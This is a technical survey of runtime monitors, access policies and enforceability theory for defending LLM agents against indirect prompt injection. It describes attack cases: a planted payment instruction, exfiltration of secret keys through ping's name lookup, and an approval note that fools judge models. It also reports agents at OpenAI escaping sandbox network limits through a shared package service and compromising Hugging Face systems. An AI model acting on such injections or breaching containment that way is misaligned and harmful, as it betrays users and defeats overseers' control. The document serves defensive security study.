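# Limits of Fixed Policies and Restricted Runtimes as Defences for Open-Ended LLM Agents

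## Fixed policies, restricted runtimes and open-ended tasks

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools may search a mailbox, edit a file, run a shell command or move money. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and language models can wrongly treat text they read as instructions, so developers have built defences that do not rely on the model behaving well. Some check each action against a policy, a rule that separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. Others confine the agent to a restricted runtime, which is an execution environment, such as an interpreter or sandbox, that offers only a limited set of operations. Both can give firm guarantees about the actions, data sources and channels that someone listed in advance, but people often want agents for open-ended tasks, where nobody can list all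 of these beforehand.

### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple loop. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model answers with a tool call, a request to run a named operation with certain arguments. Software around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model then makes another call or stops. The loop does not fix the number or order of calls.

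*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated bank, where one test task asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt. The agent calls a file-reading tool, finds a payee and an amount in the text, and calls a payment tool with those two values. Suppose the sender of the bill has added an instruction to send as much money as possible to a particular account before paying. The model receives that instruction through the same file-reading tool as the amount due. If the model follows it, the sender has used the customer's banking access without breaking into the customer's computer.

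In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent acts on their behalf. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database engine never interprets user input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence, because a model has no separate category for instructions and only predicts the next token from the text it is given. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that a less privileged party may always be able to trick.

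Even if an agent perfectly separated instructions from data, an attacker could still redirect a payment by changing the account number on the bill. The changed number contains no instruction, so the agent would pay the wrong party while doing exactly what its user asked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the same point about tool arguments in general.

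### Why the check sits outside the model

Model developers train their systems to ignore planted instructions, which helps but does not stop every attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules favoured the attackers, who saw the conversation up to the point of injection and knew the exact action they had to provoke, but also made their job harder by requiring them to keep any sign of the attack out of the final answer to the user. Those models have since had successors, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, the security company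 Gray Swan, kept rerunning the contest through August 2026.

Even a 0.5% success rate matters because an attacker can usually try again. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. On the crude assumption that attempts are independent, 500 tries at 0.5% each would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues make the objection by comparison with hardware. Processors have a no-execute bit, a marker that stops them from running data as code, and other defences build on it because it always works. A monitor that is right 99% of the time is a much weaker foundation, because attackers look for the cases it gets wrong.

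*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues for treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, assuming nothing about its behaviour and enforcing limits from outside. This does not imply that the model is hostile. The limits should hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a goal that training instilled by accident, and they should still hold after someone swaps in a different model. David C similarly advises developers to focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do.

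Researchers disagree about how far written rules can replace judgement in security decisions. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, accept the external check but think that some decisions depend too much on context for any fixed rule to express. They would let a model make those decisions, provided that it sees only narrow, structured input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that hardened models stop many attacks and that external controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness, but it rejects relying on the model as the only barrier.

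### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

The concepts behind the external check are about fifty years old. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. His panel worried about a legitimate user who writes programs to subvert the machine from within. An agent with a shell tool is in much the same position because it has real access and can write code.

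Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Any implementation must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. He assessed the Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the day, against these requirements. It confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it suspended that check whenever its operating system acted on the user's behalf, and the operating system ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

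Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that security engineers still teach. Three of them matter for agents, all from the paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege gives each program and user only the privileges the job needs. Fail-safe defaults forbid anything that isn't expressly permitted, so a mistake in the rules tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, rather than a silent breach.

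The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for these defences to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it for an operating system as all of the system's access control mechanisms, and treated it as an implementation of Anderson's reference monitor. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the reference monitor and the policy in the base. The model and most tools are outside it.

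A policy can take account of an agent's earlier steps, which matters because harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. An agent may be allowed to read a payroll file or email a supplier, for example, but not to email the supplier after reading the file. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats security as a property of an agent's behaviour over time. Xiang and colleagues write a single step as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), an action with its input and output objects. They model the policy as a predicate π over each step and the steps before it, where π(*e*) = 1 means that the step may go ahead. One of their example rules lets an agent transfer money only to verified contacts. This rule would stop the theft in the bank example, but it would also stop payment of an honest bill from a new supplier. Refusing a legitimate and necessary action in this way is a false block.

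### What the guarantee depends on

Such a defence prevents all prohibited actions if the policy states what is wanted, the action vocabulary covers what the agent can do, the monitor checks every channel, and the trusted parts work. The action vocabulary is the set of named operations and arguments used to write the policy.

That conditional is attractive because it doesn't mention the model, so its conclusion covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing can't provide that assurance. Anderson remarked that when the "tiger teams" that the authorities hired to break into computers failed, the only honest conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. But the conclusion of the conditional is guaranteed only if its conditions are met, and many of them require foresight.

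Writing a policy requires foresight about the task. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and a planted message causes the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A policy for an email assistant would very likely permit marking messages as read, so the user would miss the deadline even though the monitor enforced the policy correctly. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" fail before they can be enforced, because enforcing them requires a definition of "sensitive" that a monitor can compute, and the right definition varies with the situation.

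To write a policy that covers what an agent can do, developers must foresee how its tools could be used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how the coding agent Claude Code once asked for human approval before most shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before `ping`, which tests whether another machine responds. `ping` first looks up the machine's name on the network, and an injected instruction had the agent put secret keys into that name. The developers had `ping` on their list but had overlooked the lookup. For a shell or a web browser, no such list is ever complete, because the agent can combine commands and visit addresses that no one anticipated.

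Checking every channel requires designers to anticipate how agents could use the systems around them. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet connection. But they could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. The agents used it to communicate with one another and get around the network limits, and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* presents the incident as a failure of complete mediation and least privilege, and as a reason to build containment properly. The incident is equally good evidence that finding every channel is hard, even for a leading laboratory.

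Only the correctness of the trusted parts is largely independent of the task. Engineers can verify a small monitor once and use it for many different tasks. They still need a threat model, which states what attackers control and want. Anderson made defining the threats the first step in building a secure system. Saltzer and Schroeder were more pessimistic about this step, because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it requires showing that "every possible threat has been anticipated".

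Gaps in foresight can make an agent either less useful or less safe. Fail-safe defaults block a legitimate operation that the policy's author forgot, which makes the agent less useful but keeps the user safe. A channel that the monitor doesn't cover stays open whatever the defaults are.

### The phone app and the agent

Developers of ordinary software can often foresee what access it will need. The developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, define a set of permissions, and each app's developer picks from it. A typical app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and show the list to the user at installation. Anyone with access to the code can then check whether the app needs the permissions listed.

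Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to post a comment saying that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could access nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. Wiping its context and deriving a new policy would be safe but would discard what the agent has learned. Keeping the context means revising the policy while the context contains text from strangers.

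Suppose the agent then reads the issue, finds that it depends on another, and decides to summarise both. This is good work, but it happens the same way an injection does, because text the agent read has changed what it does next. Christodorescu and colleagues would distinguish the two by where the text came from and how large a change it causes. A policy that names only issue 745 can't make that distinction and will block the second issue's page.

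An open-ended task is one whose necessary steps, tools or data cannot all be known when the user gives it. Paying the bill is a borderline case, since the file and both tools are known at the start and only the payee and the amount are missing. Debugging is clearly open-ended, because, as Xiang and colleagues observe, no one can know at the start which files and logs a debugging agent will have to read, write or execute. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) likewise expect static, hand-written access rules to become inadequate quickly once plans change in response to new facts.

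Someone can always write a broad fixed policy for such tasks, for instance that the agent may do anything inside one code repository and nothing outside it, and the monitor will enforce it faithfully. But a broad rule gives up least privilege, because it permits the agent to follow an injected instruction to plant a backdoor in the repository. A narrow rule written in advance will refuse steps that turn out to be necessary. The remaining option is to let the rule change during the task, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned that changing permissions at the request of running programs adds much complexity. To know whether a user can reach a file, they noted, one must also ask whether that user can change the file's access list, and then who can change the right to change it.

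### Three measures

Comparing these choices takes numbers for both safety and usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues supplied the usual ones with AgentDojo, which pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no one attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.
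- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Code makes these judgements by inspecting the state of the simulated bank or mailbox, since an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. In the bank example, an agent that pays the bill and ignores the planted line counts towards utility under attack, while one that pays both the supplier and the thief counts only towards the attack success rate. An agent that refuses to do anything counts towards neither, so it gets a perfect security score without completing any tasks.

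*CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, describes a trial on 32 AgentDojo tasks in which a guard made of fixed text patterns cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to none. The guard also cut the number of user tasks completed under attack from 42 of 64 to 18.

Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. AgentDojo counts security cases, and researchers who run several attacks on a case may count it as a successful attack if any one of them works. The competition counted single attempts, including many that failed before a later one succeeded, so its 0.5% and an AgentDojo rate of 0.5% describe quite different levels of safety. Benign utility depends on the tasks in the test, and Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way.

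## What a fixed rule can enforce in theory

Computer scientists have proved that a simple monitor can enforce certain rules without error, and that no procedure can recognise every safe program. These results are compatible because they concern different problems, but writers on agent security sometimes treat the second as refuting the first.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, separates enforcement, verification and specification. Suppose a bank wants to limit what an agent can pay out in a day. Enforcement means refusing a payment that would exceed the limit, at the moment the agent requests it. Verification here means establishing, before an agent or program starts, that it will never request such a payment. Specification means choosing the limit and deciding whether a daily limit is the right rule.

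### Safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are both monitors of this kind.

A monitor that checks a program as it runs has a record of the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different input. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run by itself and every forbidden run goes wrong at a definite step, after which no continuation could put it right. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, where "safety" means that some identifiable bad event never happens.

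One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, which take one bit of memory. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it allows everything except a send. The rule that stops an agent from emailing a supplier after reading the payroll works the same way.

Many sensible policies are not safety properties. For example, a company may want its agent's emails to reveal nothing about salaries. An email reveals something if the agent would have written it differently had the salaries been different, but a monitor can't determine this from the one run it observes. It can still enforce a cruder rule against sending email after reading the salary file, but that rule also blocks harmless emails. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the looser one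 it implies, but also forbids some acceptable runs, or in the extreme case every run.

The proof also holds only if the monitor recognises the events named in the rule. Schneider warns that a system may offer "many ways to send messages", some of them hidden deep in the system, and that the definition of a send must cover them all. The network lookup that `ping` performs was a send, but the developers of Claude Code had not counted it as one.

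### Monitors that hold actions back

Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. When the program attempts an action that may turn out to be illegal, the monitor can store the action and let the program continue as if it had succeeded. If later steps make the whole sequence legal, the monitor carries out the stored actions in order. If they don't, it never carries them out. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

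Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if every run it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves every run that already obeys. By these standards, edit automata can enforce all the safety properties that a halting monitor can, and some other policies, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this rule by withholding every action until the audit occurs.

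The rules in the general class are called renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it has infinitely many legal prefixes, a prefix being the run up to some step. A legal endless run therefore keeps reaching points where the run so far is legal, and at each of them the monitor can release what it has stored. Some rules allow legal runs that never reach such a point. For example, if a program must eventually close every resource it opens, it may always open a new one before closing the last, so the whole run is legal even though something is always open.

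A more serious limit for agents is that many actions only work if they really happen. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide whether the email should have been sent, because no reply will come if nobody received the email. The same is true of queries to outside services, and agents act largely through such messages and queries.

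### A gate before irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the theory for actions that take effect immediately and irreversibly. Ray's gate is a reference monitor that observes the actions already carried out and the one the agent now proposes. It must allow the proposed action, block it or substitute another before any action is carried out. The standards are again soundness and transparency, but transparency now applies at every step, so the gate must not even delay an action in a compliant run.

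Ray proves that a gate can meet both standards exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes. A good prefix is a history of actions that has not yet broken the policy. The theorem excludes policies that no run could satisfy. A gate that can recognise good prefixes can enforce the policy by blocking any action that would stop the history from being one. If the policy is not a safety property, it forbids some endless run whose history, at every step, could still be the beginning of a compliant run. A transparent gate has to allow each action in that run, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

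A spending cap shows the theorem at work. One of Ray's rules says that the agent may not send any recipient more than an amount *c* in one day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day. When the agent proposes to send an amount *v* to recipient *k* on day *w*, the gate tests whether

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*

and, if so, allows the payment and adds *v* to the counter. Let the cap be £500. The agent pays a supplier £300, and the counter rises to 300. A further payment of £250 would bring the total to £550, so the gate blocks it and leaves the counter alone. A payment of £150 then goes through. No sequence of requests can get more than £500 to that supplier in a day, whatever the agent has read and however capable the model is. Nor does the gate ever refuse a payment that stays within the cap.

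The gate needs enough memory to keep a running total, because a gate that checked each payment separately would allow any number of £500 payments. It also needs a clock that the agent cannot change, and it must reject negative amounts, which would reduce the total.

Suppose the rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it if a confirmation will follow, because the run is then compliant. If no confirmation ever comes, the run breaks the rule, and the gate cannot undo the payment. The two cases look identical when the gate decides. The violation never becomes definite later either, because a confirmation could still arrive. The rule is therefore not a safety property, and Ray shows that no gate of this kind can enforce it.

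An edit automaton could enforce a rule that payments must be confirmed by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. That works for a confirmation from the customer's manager, but not for a receipt from the supplier, who issues one only after being paid. If each confirmation must also match a particular payment, overlapping payments raise the same difficulty as overlapping resources. The monitor may never reach a point at which every payment is settled and it can release its backlog in the original order.

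The gate cannot enforce a rule that a payment must be "confirmed within an hour", even though the deadline makes this a safety property, since a violation is definite once the hour is up. By then the gate has already let the payment go, and it cannot stop the hour from passing. Schneider made this point about a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because time still passes after it halts the program. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

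A gate can enforce a condition on its own next decision. It can block a payment until someone has confirmed the recipient's details, or block a second payment while the first remains unconfirmed. The second rule leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time, which would be close enough to what many businesses wanted.

Enforcing a rule can be much easier than working out its effects. Ray considers a policy language with two counters that a rule may raise, lower and compare with zero. A gate can enforce any policy in this language step by step, yet no program can determine, for every such policy, whether it would ever block anything. A program can answer that question for every policy in a more restricted language, where counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. That language can still express spending caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

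### Certifying a program before it runs

Agents often write programs, and a developer might prefer to approve a program once rather than watch each of its steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what such an approval could establish. In the paper's model, a gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run. The program must never perform one particular operation. The gatekeeper's rulebook can approve a program only based on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A rulebook is sound if it never approves an unsafe program.

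Violations can be confirmed. Anyone can run an unsafe program until it performs the forbidden operation, and if that happens at step 4,000, the number 4,000 is the certificate. But no sound rulebook has a certificate for every safe program. The proof reduces the question to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop:

1. Suppose that a procedure *D* could always tell whether a program halts on a given input. Number all programs, and write a program *G* that takes a number *n*, uses *D* to find out whether program *n* halts on input *n*, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When *G* runs on its own number, *D* gives the wrong answer. So *D* cannot exist.
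2. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. If another procedure could confirm every case in which a program never halts, then running the two side by side would always produce an answer, and together they would form the impossible *D*. So no procedure can confirm every case of never halting.
3. Take any program *M* and input *w*. Write a new program that first simulates *M* on *w*, with no outside effects, and performs the forbidden operation only if the simulation finishes. This new program is safe exactly when *M* never halts on *w*.
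4. Suppose that a sound rulebook had a certificate for every safe program. Searching for a certificate for the program in step 3 would then confirm, whenever it was true, that *M* never halts on *w*. Step 2 rules this out.

This problem can arise even in short, readable code. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote. A test run of a million steps found no such number, as one would expect whether or not the conjecture is true.

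For two other requirements, even a violation cannot be confirmed in general. The first is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Two runs with different secrets may have published the same text so far and still diverge later. If one of them has stopped publishing, it may only be slow, so its silence does not prove a violation. The second requirement is that a program must eventually answer every request. A request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered, and answering every request so far does not guarantee an answer to the next one.

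Pérez-Acle also shows how small an omitted safe program can be. For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety in that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the operation, so the rulebook would be unsound. The certificate therefore doesn't exist, the search never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. Its code consists of the rulebook's checking procedure plus a fixed wrapper, so a rulebook of *n* bits omits a safe program of about *n* bits. Adding a special rule for that program produces a new rulebook, which omits another safe program by the same construction.

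A time limit makes the forbidden-operation question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the whole period and observe whether it attempts the operation. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must take about as long as the time limit on some of them, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, then, a perfect check beforehand saves no time over running the program under a monitor that blocks the forbidden operation.

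These are worst cases, and ordinary programs may be much easier. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status he could establish, a test run of 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. But random programs are a poor model of code written by an agent, and an agent that reads hostile text may well produce adversarial code. Even so, a sound gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program. The theorem implies only that it will not approve some safe ones, either because it refuses them or because it never reaches a decision.

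A gatekeeper can also avoid the impossible task by not trying to classify everything. Let *O* be the programs that it is obliged to admit and *P* all the safe ones. It needs a list *A* that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement if and only if a program can decide membership in at least one such list. The eBPF verifier in Linux is a working example. It checks small programs that users want to run inside the operating system's kernel, admits those it can prove safe, and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

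How many safe programs a simple list rejects depends on what people want to run. Pérez-Acle enumerated all possible machines of a very simple type and admitted only those whose description never mentioned the forbidden operation. This list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. A better list would admit more safe programs, but someone still has to say which programs belong in *O*. That may be easy for a routine job, but nobody can do it at the start of an open-ended task such as debugging.

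### Predicting an action and refusing it

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveys the gap between how much trust an agent deserves and what it has permission to do. It applies the halting problem directly to agents, offers two proofs under the heading "Proof of Failure: Predefined Permission", and concludes that static access control cannot govern agents.

The first proof concerns a fixed set of permissions. Suppose a verifier could correctly determine, for any agent, whether it will ever generate a sequence of actions that violates the permissions. Take any program *M* and input *w*, and give an agent a system prompt with instructions to ignore all outside instructions, simulate *M* on *w*, and execute a restricted action called DELETE_ROOT if and only if *M* halts. The verifier would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when *M* halts. It would therefore solve the halting problem,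 so it cannot exist.

The second proof concerns context-aware permissions, where the system judges whether the agent's next action is secure given the situation so far. Shi and colleagues object that a harmless command such as `ls -la`, which lists files, may prepare for `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything. Checking only the next action misses this danger, and predicting the whole sequence would require simulating the agent's entire future, which raises the halting problem again. They add that a perfect filter for prompt injections would have to determine whether an input changes what the agent's program is meant to do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program.

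These arguments are sound in outline as arguments about prediction, provided that the agent has unlimited time and memory and follows its prompt exactly. They do not show that a fixed rule fails when a monitor enforces it. Suppose the first agent runs behind a gate that forbids DELETE_ROOT. The agent simulates *M* and requests DELETE_ROOT only if *M* halts, in which case the gate refuses. The gate enforces the rule perfectly without predicting whether the agent will make the request. In the second example, the gate can allow the file listing and refuse the deletion.

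Pérez-Acle makes the same distinction, noting that his theorem does not apply to a runtime monitor because the monitor changes what the program does instead of classifying the program as written. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider found that analysing a program in advance can enforce only policies that a procedure can decide from the program's text. Monitors that also have access to the text can enforce strictly more policies.

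Undecidability returns when a single permitted action contains a whole program. Suppose an agent asks to run a Python script and the gate can only allow or refuse the script as a unit. The gate must then work out in advance whether the script will break the rule, and no algorithm can do this correctly for every script. Developers can avoid this problem by also monitoring each file the script opens and each connection it makes. The gate can then judge individual operations again, but its rule must be written in terms of files and connections.

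Prediction also affects how useful an agent is. A gate can stop a forbidden step just before it runs, but by then the agent may have done part of a task that should be done completely or not at all, such as moving records from one database to another. No general method can predict which runs will end this way.

Shi and colleagues make a stronger argument that does not depend on undecidability. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A gate that receives only the request to read email must treat both uses alike. Any remedy would need a rule that distinguishes them, which often requires a judgement about meaning.

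### Rules that depend on a judgement

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can evaluate every term in the rule correctly. The gate can do this when it only has to add up payments. Another of Ray's rules forbids the agent from emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but no program reliably determines whether a text contains personal data. For example, a nine-digit number might be an identity number or an order number.

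In practice a classifier or another language model makes this judgement. It scores each proposed email on how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks everything above a threshold. Violations that score low get through as misses, and legitimate emails that score high become false blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate emails.

For a single decision, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to find the best possible trade-off between the two errors. Each tolerated miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs form a curve. No combination of judges using the same information can get below this curve, but better information can lower it. For example, if the judge's input also shows that the nine-digit number came from the orders database, the judge can separate cases that previously looked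 the same.

Catching more violations can mean blocking many legitimate requests. Ray had 23 models score 132 short texts from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, Ray set a threshold intended to keep misses to 10%. It missed about 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The threshold was overcautious because there were only 35 violations to calibrate on, and the judges saw no context. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, with the same 10% target, a small judge falsely blocked 58% of legitimate calls, while a larger model from the same family blocked only 3%. The trade-off between misses and false blocks therefore depends heavily on the judge and the material, and no single figure describes it for semantic rules.

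Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If a gate falsely blocks 1% of legitimate actions and its errors at different steps are independent, a compliant run of 40 steps has a probability of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, of finishing without interruption. The gate therefore interrupts about 33% of compliant runs. To bring this down to 5%, it would need a false-block rate of about 0.13% per step.

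Independence between errors is a strong assumption, since a judge that mistakes one customer's order numbers for identity numbers will probably do so repeatedly in the same run. The gate would interrupt 40% of runs if no run contained more than one error, but only 1% if all the errors fell in the same few runs, where it would block every step it checked. An interruption is not always a failure, because the agent may find another permitted route or a person may approve the step.

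Misses accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successful injections do. A skilled attacker will also try to raise the miss rate. Ray added a 16-token note, worded as prior approval from an administrator, to the text that the judges saw. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Such a note would not affect the spending counter.

A gate's effect on whole tasks also cannot be predicted from its error rates alone, because an agent does something else after a refusal. The gate and the agent have to be run together. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until an action is blocked. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. In an experiment that ran 389 tasks with and without a gate, one gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when the gate was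 present.

### The choice of rule

Every theorem in this section assumes that a policy has already been chosen. Even if the £500 daily cap per recipient is always enforced, an attacker with ten bank accounts can collect £5,000 a day, because the rule doesn't limit the total. A global cap would limit that loss, but it would also stop the agent from paying legitimate bills with a large total. Neither Schneider's theorem nor Ray's can determine which cap the customer would prefer.

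Mistakes in a policy matter more when the policy is enforced perfectly. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, notes that an enforcement layer without judgement will carry out a policy's defects "exactly as written". Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck of the field, partly because language models often change the meaning of a requirement when they translate it into formal terms.

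Some intentions are also hard to state in the gate's vocabulary. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file that the agent has copied from a confidential one and not rewritten since. The rule can refer directly to copying and writing if the agent has a separate tool for each. With only a general shell, the monitor receives each action as a line of text, and the rule becomes an approximation.

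The bank customer wants the money to reach the supplier who is owed it. A gate can detect an altered account number on the bill only if someone has given the gate the correct number, or a reliable way to find it, before the agent requests the payment.

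## Rules that check each tool call

Most practical gates check tool calls, because an ordinary program can compare a call's name and arguments with a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a checker in *Progent*.

### One call through a checker

A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com.

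By the time the agent reads that message, four rules are in force. They permit it to search for the task email, look up the user's Slack name, read the 20 most recent emails, and send Slack messages to that one name. In Progent's notation, the last of these looks roughly like this:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
  fallback return "Not allowed: wrong recipient"
```

Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, and the fallback determines what happens when a call is blocked. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern.

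Suppose the injection works, and the model generates a call to `send_email` with Eve's address and the contents of the inbox as arguments. The checker looks up the rules for `send_email` and tests any that forbid the call before any that allow it. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the outcome. There are no rules for `send_email` here, so the checker blocks the call by default.

The model receives an error message in place of the tool's result. The message gives the reason, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task. In the example, the agent then proposes a Slack message to "alice", which matches the rule above, and the summary is sent. The author of a rule can also have it stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

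The attacker's text can't affect this comparison, but a person or a language model has to write the rules. With Progent, a company can write permanent rules, and a language model writes others from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model can also propose changes during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on hand-written rules being correct and complete. Progent comes with programs that check the rules for type errors and overlapping conditions, but neither can detect a missing rule.

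### A refund limit

Brooker (2026) argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that developers use agents because they can work around problems nobody anticipated, but that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by influencing their reasoning. He therefore proposes putting the agent in a "box", an environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, and having the gateway check every tool call. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, and never more than the customer paid, the company can calculate the most it could lose in refunds without considering prompt injection.

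Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway. Its rules are in Cedar, a language for authorisation policies. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a certain principal (the user or program making the request) on a certain resource, and can add conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Brooker's example, somewhat simplified, is:

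```
permit(principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.username == "refund-agent" &&
       context.amount < 500 };
```

This rule holds whatever the model does, but it is much weaker than the limit in his argument. An agent could repeatedly refund $499 on a $20 order. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that Cedar itself keeps no record of earlier requests. To enforce the stronger limit, a trusted component would have to look up what the customer paid and whether the company has already refunded the order, and supply both facts with each request. The agent can't supply these facts, because an injection could make it give false ones.

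Many business rules are about this simple. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) analysed the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service, in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They judged that rules in code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple, low-overhead checks. For example, the airline agent must not cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it, which the software can check in the booking record. Adding such checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed and often increased it, perhaps because a refusal prompts the agent to try a permitted alternative.

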